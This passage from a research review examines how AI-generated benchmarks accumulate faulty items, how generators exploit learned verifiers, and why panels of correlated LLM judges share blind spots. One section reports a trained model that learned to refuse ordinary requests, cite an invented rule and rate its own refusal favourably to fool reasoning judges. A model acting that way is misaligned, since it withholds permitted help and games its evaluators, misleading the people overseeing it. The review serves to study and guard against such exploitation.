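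Human annotators then checked 301 questions that had passed every automatic test and found at least one defect in 49 (16.3 per cent). The annotators also rejected awkward Korean and unnatural situations, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 10 per cent in RARE. Only six questions failed the criterion closest to validity, which was whether the listed knowledge and the facts of the case support the keyed answer. After another round of revision using the annotators' reasons, 35 of the 49 passed. Eight of the other 14 failed a criterion they had met before, so even questions revised on human advice need to be checked again.

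The low failure rate on that criterion does not cover errors in the list of knowledge. GPT-5.5 wrote the list using a worked solution that another model had generated and no expert had verified. The annotators, who were trained for the task but were not specialists in law or medicine, compared the key with the list. If the list misstated a rule of Korean tax law, a question built on that mistake could pass.

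Other models' results on the final 287 questions are somewhat reassuring. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the keyed answer on about 92 per cent of them, so at most about 8 per cent can have a wrong key, unless it sometimes made the same mistake as GPT-5.5. Shared mistakes are a real possibility because both models come from OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from a different company, chose the keyed answer on about 85 per cent.

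Kim and colleagues report combined human results for first-attempt and revised questions. Separate figures would show whether the auditor's reasons had helped the generator satisfy the auditor without fixing the question's defects. If, for example, 10 per cent of the questions accepted at the first attempt and 22 per cent of the revised ones had defects, the combined rate would still be close to 16 per cent.

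### Revising towards a chosen difficulty

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for AI agents that analyse scientific data, such as data from a gene experiment or a set of medical images. It can revise a task over several rounds, whereas KLEAR stops after one automatic revision. An agent plans a task, builds the data files and computes the answer. Several solvers then attempt the task. A judge reads their work, decides whether the task has a definite answer that can be graded, and rates its difficulty by how often the solvers succeed. If the task is not both gradable and hard, the agent revises it.

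Reading the solvers' work gives this judge an advantage over one that sees only the question and the key. If three solvers make three different reasonable assumptions, the judge can see that the task is ambiguous. But the stopping rule also creates a risk. If the judge mistakes an ambiguous task for a gradable one, the task's low success rate makes it more likely to be accepted. There are many chances to make this mistake in scientific analysis, because the questions deliberately leave out the method, and two defensible ways of cleaning the same data may give different answers.

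AutoSciBench also carries lessons from one task to the next. After the revisions end, an agent writes a short summary of which designs were too easy and which changes made them harder, for use in later tasks. The generator can so adapt to its judge even if its weights never change. If the agent recommends a design that was hard only because it was ambiguous, the same fault can spread across topics, much as a shared mistake spread across prompts in *Wrong the Same Way*.

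Solvers scored 22.4 percentage points lower on the generated tasks than on human-written ones in computational biology, and 25.5 points lower in materials science. The generated tasks also received higher average quality ratings. The system kept revising tasks until solvers failed them, so the lower scores alone don't show that the tasks test science better.

A developer can instead aim for a particular difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimate each question's difficulty from the results of many models. In their statistical model, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

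σ(θⱼ − bᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance. The researchers then place all the questions on a scale from easiest to hardest and look for gaps. If a model improves only on questions whose difficulty falls inside a gap, its benchmark score may not change at all.

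The BenchFill method rewrites existing questions so that the new versions fall into the largest gaps. Adding three questions to each benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21 to 39 per cent. This method rewards invalid questions less than always asking for harder ones does, because a question that every model fails cannot fill a gap in the middle of the scale.

However, a question that half the models answer "correctly" because they happen to share the writer's assumption would fit there well. Mira's question about the coloured balls could be one. Its estimated difficulty would look ordinary, since this formula uses the same relationship between ability and success for every question and varies only the difficulty. Three such questions would hardly affect the average of a large benchmark, but they would matter much more to a developer who used it as Sun and colleagues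 intend, to detect progress in the range where those three are the only questions.

### Searching for better instructions

*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) optimises the whole harness, which is the set of instructions, scripts and settings an agent follows to write, check and score benchmark tasks. The search has two loops. In the inner loop, Claude Sonnet 5 follows the current harness and writes new tasks based on old ones. In the outer loop, it reads the results and changes the harness.

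After each round, two proxy models, Claude Sonnet 5 itself and GPT-5.4, attempt the tasks. The reward rises as the gap between their scores widens and as their average score falls, which favours hard tasks that still separate the models. The agent then proposes three to five changes to the harness. A language model rates each proposal from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including difficulty, the reliability of the scoring and the validity of the tasks. The agent applies the best proposal before the next round.

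The system has two optimisation targets. The reward comes from scores that a program computes, while a learned judge chooses among the proposals. The judge receives the results of past rounds but has to predict what each change will do, so it could choose a proposal that sounds rigorous but doesn't improve the tasks.

The harness also filters tasks for validity. Every task comes with a small scoring program, which must accept the keyed answer, reject a wrong one and report an error for a badly formatted one. For mathematics, a program written by the agent must also reproduce the key. These checks are useful, especially because most of the new mathematics tasks are counting problems that a program can solve by listing every case, but they protect mainly against mistakes in calculation. If the agent assumed that Mira puts the first ball back, it would write the same assumption into its program,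 which would then reproduce 25/64.

The first round of programming tasks shows the danger of rewarding low scores without investigating them. Sonnet scored only 30 per cent, but the agent investigated and found that 121 of 180 attempts by the two models had failed because of their format, for instance because an answer came with an explanation around it. After the agent changed the harness to require clear answer markers, Sonnet's score rose to 95 per cent. A search based only on average scores would not have prompted this fix.

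The researchers used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, to produce 30 new problems over five rounds. They then tested models that had not been used in the search, with step-by-step reasoning turned on for this test.

| Model | Role in the search | Original AIME 2024 | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Writer and proxy | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proxy | 6.7% | 10.0% |
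| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | 90.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | None | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 83.3% | 16.7% |

The scores of the three outside models fell by 37 to 67 points. The drop was smaller on the programming tasks, ranging from 2 points for DeepSeek to 21 for Gemini. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new benchmarks are challenging and distinguish between models. The difficulty does carry over to other models, so the search did not merely find quirks of the two proxies.

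### Why lower scores leave validity open

The table also shows that Sonnet, surprisingly, scored below all three outside models on the original problems but above all three on the new ones. Sonnet may be better at mathematics, and the older models may have seen the 2024 problems in training. But the search also favoured Sonnet. GPT-5.4 scored near zero throughout, so the gap between the two proxies depended mostly on how many tasks Sonnet could solve. A task whose answer key relied on an assumption typical of Sonnet would have widened the gap, just as a task requiring more skill would.

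Writing the questions does not seem to give a model such an advantage by itself. In *BenchBench*, where nobody optimised the questions against particular models, models usually gained little from answering questions written by their own family. In the English computer science set, Claude did 9 points worse on its own questions than on those of other families. If Sonnet's advantage is partly an artefact, the search is a more likely cause than authorship. The ranking is uncertain in any case, because it rests on only 30 questions. In another comparison, Kimi's reported score is 54 per cent, plus or minus 22 points.

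Chen and colleagues report that the outside models also wrote longer reasoning on the new mathematics problems, with Kimi's growing from about 14,000 to 29,000 tokens. They take this as a sign that the problems require more thought. But *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* found that reasoning models also write at great length when a question lacks a necessary condition, so long reasoning does not show whether a problem is hard or defective.

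Some of the added difficulty comes from stricter rules for the form of the answer. The researchers classified 70 per cent of the new mathematics tasks and 91 per cent of the programming tasks as harder partly for this reason. The judge had instructions to reject proposals that create difficulty through fragile formatting. A strict format can be fair if the question states it clearly, but a model that loses marks for breaking it may still be able to do the mathematics.

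The researchers assessed quality directly by asking Claude Opus 5, which had no role in the search, whether each task was consistent and well formed, whether it tested the intended skill, and whether its scoring program reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. In the final round, Opus judged that 70 per cent of the tasks in both subjects met all three criteria. The average over all rounds was 44 per cent for programming and 49 per cent for mathematics, so quality seems to have improved during the search. This is evidence against a steady drift towards faulty tasks, although the tasks got worse in some rounds and Opus may miss some of the same faults as Sonnet.

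The same figures mean that Opus found a problem in 30 per cent of the final tasks. Some of these problems, such as an easy shortcut, make a task less useful without making it invalid. The first and third questions bear more directly on validity. In programming, 5 per cent of the tasks failed the first and 10 per cent failed the third, so between 10 and 15 per cent failed at least one. In mathematics the range was 10 to 17 per cent. If a developer published the final round without removing these tasks, at least one in ten tasks in the benchmark would be defective, according to a strong judge.

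People were involved only in checking Opus. They judged a sample of the tasks, of unstated size, and agreed with its overall verdict 80 per cent of the time and with its verdict on whether a task tests the intended skill 68 per cent of the time. These rates don't show how often people rejected tasks that Opus approved, or approved tasks that it rejected. If Opus approved 70 per cent of the sample overall, people could have approved anything from 50 to 90 per cent. To show what share of the approved tasks was faulty, the researchers would have had to report how many of them people rejected, as Cho and Lee did for their filters.

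### The missing experiment

These results don't show a clear rise in faults as optimisation pressure increases. In the two filtering systems with usable human labels, 1 and 10 per cent of accepted items were faulty. In KLEAR, which adds revision, 2 per cent were faulty on the closest measure of validity, but its annotators checked less. The search has no comparable human estimate. The subjects, models and definitions of a fault also differ, and these differences could easily outweigh any effect of optimisation.

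Training a generator on a learned verifier's reward puts the strongest pressure on the verifier, but no known benchmark produced this way has had its faults measured independently. To fill this gap, an experiment would need to save copies of the generator before, during and after training, and have each copy write the same number of drafts on the same topics. Experts would then label a random sample of the drafts without knowing which copy wrote each one or whether the verifier accepted it. They would first solve each question without seeing the answer key, since a plausible key can keep them from noticing that the question omits a condition. They would also have to test the scoring rule on several correct answers written in different ways.

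The sample would have to include rejected drafts. A fall in v and a rise in F can increase the faulty share of accepted items by the same amount, as in the earlier worked example, so an audit of accepted items alone can't distinguish the two causes. Only a rise in F is a sign of exploitation, and it calls for a better verifier. Labeling both accepted and rejected drafts would give v, T and F for every copy of the generator.

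F should also be broken down by type of fault. If the verifier fails to detect 60 per cent of missing conditions but only 5 per cent of wrong calculations, and training exploits this weakness, missing conditions should make up a growing share of the faulty drafts, even if the verifier's error rate for each type stays the same. A rise in F without this shift would suggest another cause, such as better writing that makes every type of fault harder to notice.

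When R-Zero rewarded its generator for moderately difficult questions, the questions became less valid, even though there was no separate validity verifier to fool. A good experiment would therefore control for difficulty by comparing at least four generators: one trained only for difficulty, one only for acceptance by the verifier, one for both, and one left untrained. If, at the same level of difficulty, the generator trained for both produced more faults than the one trained only for difficulty, the verifier's reward would be the likely cause. Each run would need repeating with different random seeds, because identical setups in the answer-training experiments sometimes ended very differently.

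Finally, the researchers would have to test a range of models on the accepted items, correct or remove the faulty ones, and score the models again. The same share of faulty items can have very different effects. If every model fails the faulty items, all scores drop but the ranking stays the same. If one model family gains points on them because of its usual assumptions, that family moves up in the ranking.

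## Why the hardest items are the most often faulty

Faulty items can build up in a benchmark even if nobody trains a generator, because selecting items that models fail favours faulty ones, as the earlier calculation showed. The effect grows as models get stronger, because they answer more valid items correctly but still match a wrong answer key only if they make the same mistake as its author. Suppose 5 per cent of items are faulty and models fail nine in ten of those. If the models also fail half the valid items, 9 per cent of the items they fail are faulty. That share rises to 49 per cent if they fail only one valid item in twenty.

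Land and Bikel (2026) measured this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks that 114 models had attempted. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each answer key, then judged whether the key was right. Among the 200 items that models failed most often, 73.5 per cent had a wrong key, leaving aside items with no clear best answer. Their figures imply that about 7 per cent of all items had a wrong key or no clear best answer. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because GPT-5.4 was more likely to reject a key when strong models had argued against it.

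### RankJudge and its hardest pairs

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a judge benchmark written entirely by a language model. Each item is a pair of conversations in which an assistant answers questions about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation should be clean, and the other should contain one flaw in one turn, such as an answer that contradicts an earlier one. A judge scores only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and correctly identifies which of seven types of flaw it contains. Nobody has to label the items, because the generator's instructions already specify all three answers.

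The key is wrong if the generator fails to follow those instructions, so GPT-5.5, which wrote the conversations, also checked them in three steps:

1. The plan for the pair had to make sense.
2. The finished conversations had to follow the plan, with the intended flaw in the intended turn and no others.
3. The document had to support every factual claim outside the flawed turn.

These checks removed 6, 163 and 210 of the 1,200 pairs, which left 821. Tang and colleagues then ran 21 judges on the pairs and dropped another 118 that every judge got right or every judge got wrong, since these say nothing about which judge is better. For the remaining 703, they estimated a strength θ for each judge and each pair, as if the two were opponents in a match. The probability that judge j gets pair q right is

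θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q),

so the pairs with the highest ratings are those that defeat even strong judges.

The researchers read 120 of the 703 pairs themselves and found problems in 17, or 14 per cent. These included pairs with a second flaw and pairs whose flaw fitted more than one type. The problems were concentrated among the hardest pairs, and almost all the easier ones had none.

For a second test, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 100 pairs from the hardest fifth, the next fifth or the easiest three fifths. Training on the easiest group gave more than twice the score of training on the hardest, as one would expect if the hardest pairs had the most wrong labels. They removed the 17 problem pairs, then the hardest 5 per cent of the rest (another 34), and published the remaining 652.

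Both tests are weaker than they look. The paper calls the 120 pairs a random sample, but an appendix describes annotators working through pairs already suspected of being noisy. They could see the judges' verdicts, started with pairs that most judges had missed, and only skimmed those where the judges agreed with the key, so they would probably have found more problems among the hard pairs even if the easy ones had as many. A small model may also learn little from very hard examples even when the labels are right, which could explain the training result. The test pairs were clean ones from the audit, and most were probably fairly easy, like the pairs in the group that did best.

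If the sample was random, the cut was also too small. At a rate of 14 per cent, about 83 of the 583 unread pairs would have problems. Removing 34 pairs would leave at least 49 of these, or 7.5 per cent of the published benchmark. If the annotators mostly read suspicious pairs, the true share is lower, but the audit can't show how much lower.

In most of the problem pairs, the flaw is that the assistant picks one reading of an ambiguous question instead of asking which the user meant. This flaw accounts for 11 of the 17 problem pairs and 23 of the 34 pairs that Tang and colleagues cut for difficulty. To label such a pair correctly, the verifier has to decide whether the question is really ambiguous, which is the same decision the judge got wrong about Mira's question.

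How hard a pair is also depends on which model wrote it. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer of a smaller set of pairs, Claude rose from eleventh to third among the judges and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. *BenchBench* found little advantage for models answering questions they had written, so the effect may be specific to judging. But a developer who looks for faults only among difficult items could miss mistakes that the generator and the tested models share, because items with those mistakes look easy.

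### Exam questions that became easier after correction

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful comparison because people wrote its 2,500 questions. Its organisers also filtered by model performance, rejecting submissions that leading models could already answer. A question with a wrong key easily passes this filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

For *HLE-Verified*, experts checked every question and key, and several models attempted each question eight times to help identify suspicious cases. The experts approved 668 items unchanged. Two teams then independently proposed corrections to items that seemed repairable, and a final group of experts chose or combined these corrections to produce 1,143 revised items. In one of these, the original key named the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage that paralysed an eye nerve. The remaining 689 items are uncertain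 rather than known to be wrong. Some need specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked, and the experts disagreed on others.

Some of the 1,143 revisions don't affect scores because they corrected only the worked solution. For most models, the overall score rose about a quarter as much as the score on items whose question or answer key had changed. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the changed items made up about a quarter of the test.

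| Model | All items, original | Faulty items, original | Same items, corrected | All items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 36.4% |

Before correction, the faulty items were much harder than average. After correction, they were 1 to 14 points easier than average for all seven models with published results. This suggests that they had seemed hard mainly because they were faulty. The faults lowered all seven models' scores but did not change their ranking.

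The correction process may have exaggerated the effect. Models helped to find suspicious items, drafted some of the corrections and audited the results, so some corrected answers may just be the ones models tend to give. The items experts could repair may also be easier than those they left uncertain. And nobody has audited the submissions the organisers rejected, so we can't tell how many of the faults came from selecting questions that models failed.

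Physicists later found a similar rate of faults when they reviewed some of the exam's physics questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models check one another's reasoning. They closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Of the 90 questions intended for the main study, they dropped 11, for reasons such as being ill-posed or having more than one defensible answer. One of these asked about metal fatigue and required an assumed maximum number of load cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is equally standard. They also corrected the keys of 14 of the remaining 79 questions, so 25 of the 90, or 28 per cent, had a faulty question or key. The 90 were not a random sample, because the researchers had already excluded questions with images, multiple-choice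 questions and those that only tested recall.

### Poor wording and extra wrong options

A question can also become harder without having a wrong answer key. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use when writing exams. Some rules concern validity, such as having exactly one best answer, and others concern presentation, such as listing numerical options in order.

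Ten models averaged 75 per cent on items that broke at least two rules and 83 per cent on the rest. Their average was lower on the first group in all 11 benchmarks that had items of both kinds. Removing the items that broke at least two rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less.

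The judges used to detect these flaws were only moderately reliable. The best one agreed with human labels 82 per cent of the time on items from AI benchmarks, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74 per cent of the time. If judges tend to flag questions as poorly worded when they are merely difficult, the true effect on scores is smaller than the measured one.

Balepur and colleagues also found that items with writing errors were, on average, better at distinguishing strong models from weak ones. *BenchBench* had suggested that ambiguity and wrong answer keys add noise and make items worse at this. Both may be right, because many of the 19 rules concern clumsy wording, which a strong model may handle better than a weak one. But a developer can't assume that choosing the items that best separate models will remove the flawed ones.

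MMLU-Pro shows how making a benchmark harder can add faults. It took questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and used a language model to write additional wrong options. Average accuracy fell from 79 per cent on the original to 63 per cent, but according to the judges, the share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10 to 22 per cent. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", and one of the supposedly wrong options is "does not change". Models split between the two, so the item looks harder although the physics is the same. Extra options also make guessing less successful, so the faults can't explain the whole fall in accuracy.

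### When a judge's verdict does the selecting

Selecting outputs by a judge's verdict can concentrate errors in the same way. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 model outputs that an automatic safety judge had marked as harmful. They considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78 per cent of the judge's positive verdicts were wrong. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but its counts fit its statement that outputs become rarer as the harm score rises.) The researchers rechecked 90 labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95 per cent of them on whether the output was harmful.

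As with topics on which few drafts are valid, a judge can produce this result even if it is rarely wrong, because most of the outputs in such tests are harmless. If 1 per cent of outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90 per cent of these and 3 per cent of the harmless ones, about 77 per cent of the outputs it flags will be harmless.

The study also tested four other judges and concluded that they did little better than chance on average. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the outputs. The first judge had marked all of them as harmful, and the researchers balanced the set so that half really were. A second judge that always agreed with the first would therefore score 50 per cent, even if both were accurate on ordinary outputs. The low scores show that the judges share many errors, but they don't measure how often the judges are wrong in general.

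### Telling hard items from faulty ones

A valid question at the limit of what models can do should also have a high failure rate, so a high failure rate alone does not show that an item is faulty. Comparing which models fail can help to distinguish the two cases. Stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones if the item is valid but hard, and less often if the key is wrong.

Land and Bikel turned this idea into a test. The formula that Sun and colleagues used to estimate difficulty assumes that a sufficiently able model will almost always get an item right. Land and Bikel instead write the probability of matching the key as

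c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates models. The chance of a match is c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. They fitted each item once with d = 1, as for a valid item, and once with d = 0, as for an item whose key strong models reject. If the second version fits better, the item is suspicious.

The test flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 classified 81 per cent of these as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3 per cent of the others. Leaving aside matters of opinion, the answer key was wrong for 95 per cent of the 200 most suspicious items, compared with 73.5 per cent of the 200 items with the highest failure rate.

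The test can still flag valid items. It flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions that experts had validated. On those six, weak models seemed to guess while strong ones agreed on a tempting wrong option, which is the same pattern a wrong key produces. The test also can't assess an item that every model fails, because it relies on differences between weak and strong models. A new benchmark of extremely hard questions could contain many such items. Few developers can run 114 models, and the test is less precise with fewer. Wrong keys made up 98 per cent of the 100 most suspicious items with all 114 models, 85 per cent with 15 and 71 per cent with seven.

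### What it costs to delete the hardest items

HLE-Verified argues for leaving out doubtful items because a faulty item distorts comparisons between models, while losing a valid one mainly reduces coverage. This makes sense when experts have examined an item and found no good reason to trust it. The argument is less convincing as a reason to delete items just because models fail them.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them are faulty, and 30 of the faulty items are among the hardest 50. Deleting the hardest 50 lowers the faulty share from 5 to 2.1 per cent but also removes 20 valid items. Although those 20 are only 2 per cent of the benchmark, they may be most of the items that can separate the two best models. Deleting them also favours current models, because a later model that could answer them would get no credit for it.

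The loss can also fall mainly on one skill. Tang and colleagues' final cut removed 18 per cent of the remaining pairs about ambiguous questions, but none of those about made-up answers or unnecessary refusals. The ranking of the judges hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.997), so the hardest pairs had little effect on it, good or bad. A cut of this size could matter more in a benchmark where the leading models' scores are close together.

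Repairing faulty items keeps a benchmark's coverage, but language models can't yet do it reliably. Balepur and colleagues had three models rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, using a list of each question's writing errors. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent, but 56 to 68 per cent of the rewritten questions had a new error.

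A developer can avoid some of these problems by having experts read the hardest items first and deleting only those in which they find a fault. Items that the experts can't settle can go into a separate set, as in HLE-Verified. The experts will have read mostly hard items, so estimating the benchmark's overall fault rate requires a random sample of all its items, including easy ones.

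## Held-out verifiers and panels of judges

Expert reading is slow and expensive, so developers often use other language models as judges first. They can keep one verifier out of training and compare its verdicts with those of the verifier used for the reward, or combine the verdicts of several judges. Both methods work only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

### What a gap between two verifiers reveals

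Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random error.

If two judges score the same item on the same scale, subtracting one score from the other removes the true quality and any bias the judges share. Averaged over many items, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving mainly the difference between the judges' remaining biases. A growing gap between the proxy and reference rewards is therefore good evidence that the generator is exploiting the training verifier. A gap that stays small does not show that the items are sound, because the judges may share the bias being exploited.

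Suppose the training judge accepts 1,000 items, of which 300 are faulty. Of the faulty items, 100 contain wrong arithmetic, and the held-out judge rejects them. The other 200 omit a condition, as Mira's question does, and the held-out judge accepts them too. If it also wrongly rejects 35 of the 700 valid items, it rejects 135 in total. The developer sees a rejection rate of 13.5 per cent, although 30 per cent of the items are faulty.

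Two verifiers are more likely to share a bias if they have a common origin. In 2022 Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of human comparisons, using one to train a language model and the other to measure the result. Both had learned from the same pretraining data, so the gap between them may have understated the problem, according to Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*

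Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Then one reward model picked the best of several answers, and the others scored its picks. Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated the picks, while those from other runs scored them clearly lower. The difference persisted in larger models. A second verifier fine-tuned from the same base model is therefore a poor choice for a held-out check.

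### When a held-out verifier stops being held out

A developer can lose the benefit of a held-out verifier without ever using it in training. In the example above, the obvious next step is to discard the 135 items that the held-out judge rejected. This lowers the share of faulty items from 30 per cent to 23 per cent, or 200 of the remaining 865. But the held-out judge has now served as a second filter and accepts every remaining item, so the developer can no longer use its verdicts to estimate how many are faulty.

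Choosing checkpoints has a similar effect. Suppose a developer saves 20 copies of the generator during training, tests 200 items from each, and keeps the copy with the highest held-out score. If the verifier would accept 70 per cent of the items from every copy in the long run, the winner will score about 76 per cent on average by luck. Larger samples reduce this error, but the choice still favours copies whose faults the held-out verifier happens to miss. The same applies to a developer who keeps rewriting the generator's prompt until the held-out score improves.

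Using a held-out verifier to choose once between two checkpoints does little harm, but using it for many choices amounts to searching against it. A developer who needs a verifier for these choices should keep another one unused until the final measurement. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the reference reward for both the final and the best checkpoint. If developers use the reference verifier to pick the best checkpoint, only the final checkpoint's score is free of this selection effect.

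### Outputs that fooled the held-out judge too

A generator can also learn to fool a judge that gave it no reward during training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold" judge. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained three language models using the smaller judges' scores as the reward, and the gold judge scored the trained models' answers.

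Most of the trained models learned to get nearly the maximum score from their own judge. When that judge did not reason, the gold judge's scores eventually fell, as in earlier experiments on overoptimisation. When the models' own judge reasoned at length, the gold judge's scores rose as well, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps, so these runs would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the two judges' scores.

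The researchers discovered the problem by reading 100 outputs from one of the models. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and then assess its own refusal favourably. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt to target this pattern did not help. The same tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model to Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6 per cent of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. Its win rate on the benchmark's harder prompts was lower, at 39.1 per cent, and the other two trained models did not do as well.

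The small judges' accuracy does not explain which exploits carried over to the gold judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge at 89.3. A judge that did not reason but had rubrics written by the gold judge scored 89.7, yet training against it produced an obvious gap between its rewards and the gold judge's. Training against judges that had learned to reason without copying the gold judge's reasoning also produced an obvious gap. The most likely explanation is that copying the gold judge's reasoning also copied some of its blind spots, which the generator found by training against the copy.

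A developer should therefore avoid checking a training verifier with the model that taught it. This precaution would not have been enough here, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled, although it had taught none of the judges. Gupta and Joshi list exploitation of the reference judge itself as an open problem.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A developer might use several held-out judges, since any one of them can fail. Three independent judges that each accept 10 per cent of faulty items will all accept the same faulty item 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three identical judges will do so 10 per cent of the time, because the second and third always agree with the first.

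Real panels lie somewhere in between. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The result is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the panel's does. Nine judges are worth nine votes if r is 0, one vote if r is 1, and two votes if r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/r, or 2.3 votes.

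Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families on four tasks of 1,000 items each. In three of the tasks, the judges had to decide how short texts relate, for instance whether one follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each of these items, and their majority label counted as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judges had to decide which of two answers is better.

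| Task | Average correlation (r) | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, although a developer would need labelled items to identify that member. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1 per cent of these unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the judges had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between them and left the panel worth 1.9 independent votes.

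Ambiguous items, on which people also disagree, may explain some of these errors but can't be the main reason, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed.

Kohli's r covers every error on every item, but a benchmark developer needs to know how often the judges accept the same faulty items. The number of effective votes does not measure this. Suppose three judges each accept 10 per cent of faulty items, and half of these acceptances come from a blind spot they all share. All three then accept about 5 per cent of faulty items, 50 times the rate for independent judges. Adding judges with the same blind spot cannot bring this rate below 5 per cent.

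### Judges from different companies

Choosing judges from different companies, the usual remedy, helped very little in Kohli's experiment. On MNLI, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the full panel.

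An earlier and much larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), suggests why. It examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with an expected 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A developer who assembles a panel from the best available models may therefore be choosing the ones most likely to share mistakes and to confirm a wrong answer key, as the judge did with Mira's question.

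*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. These correlations are harder to interpret, in part because some of the questions may have appeared in the training data. The measure also subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast, so the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts had nothing in common.

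In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for answers to which a verifier assigned high probability, and compared a verifier from the model's own family with one from another. The trained model beat the untrained one in 63 per cent of comparisons when the verifier was a copy of the same Qwen model, and in 70 per cent when it was a Gemma model. However, that Gemma verifier was also much larger, and the smallest Gemma verifier gave the weakest results of all the real verifiers. Language models judged the comparisons, and the researchers did not test long training runs, where exploitation would be most likely to appear.

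In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 revise programs in response to a verifier's objections, then ran them to see whether they worked. The success rate was 85.2 per cent when GPT-4.1 checked its own programs and 86.1 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The second figure comes from three trials that varied by about 3 points, so there is no clear difference. Neither experiment measured how many faulty outputs the verifier accepted before and after optimisation, which a developer would most like to know.

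### Weighting judges by their errors

A developer can improve how existing judges' scores are combined instead of looking for better judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this without labelled items. It measures how the judges' scores rise and fall together and separates this shared variation into hidden factors. It treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as shared biases, such as a preference for long answers.

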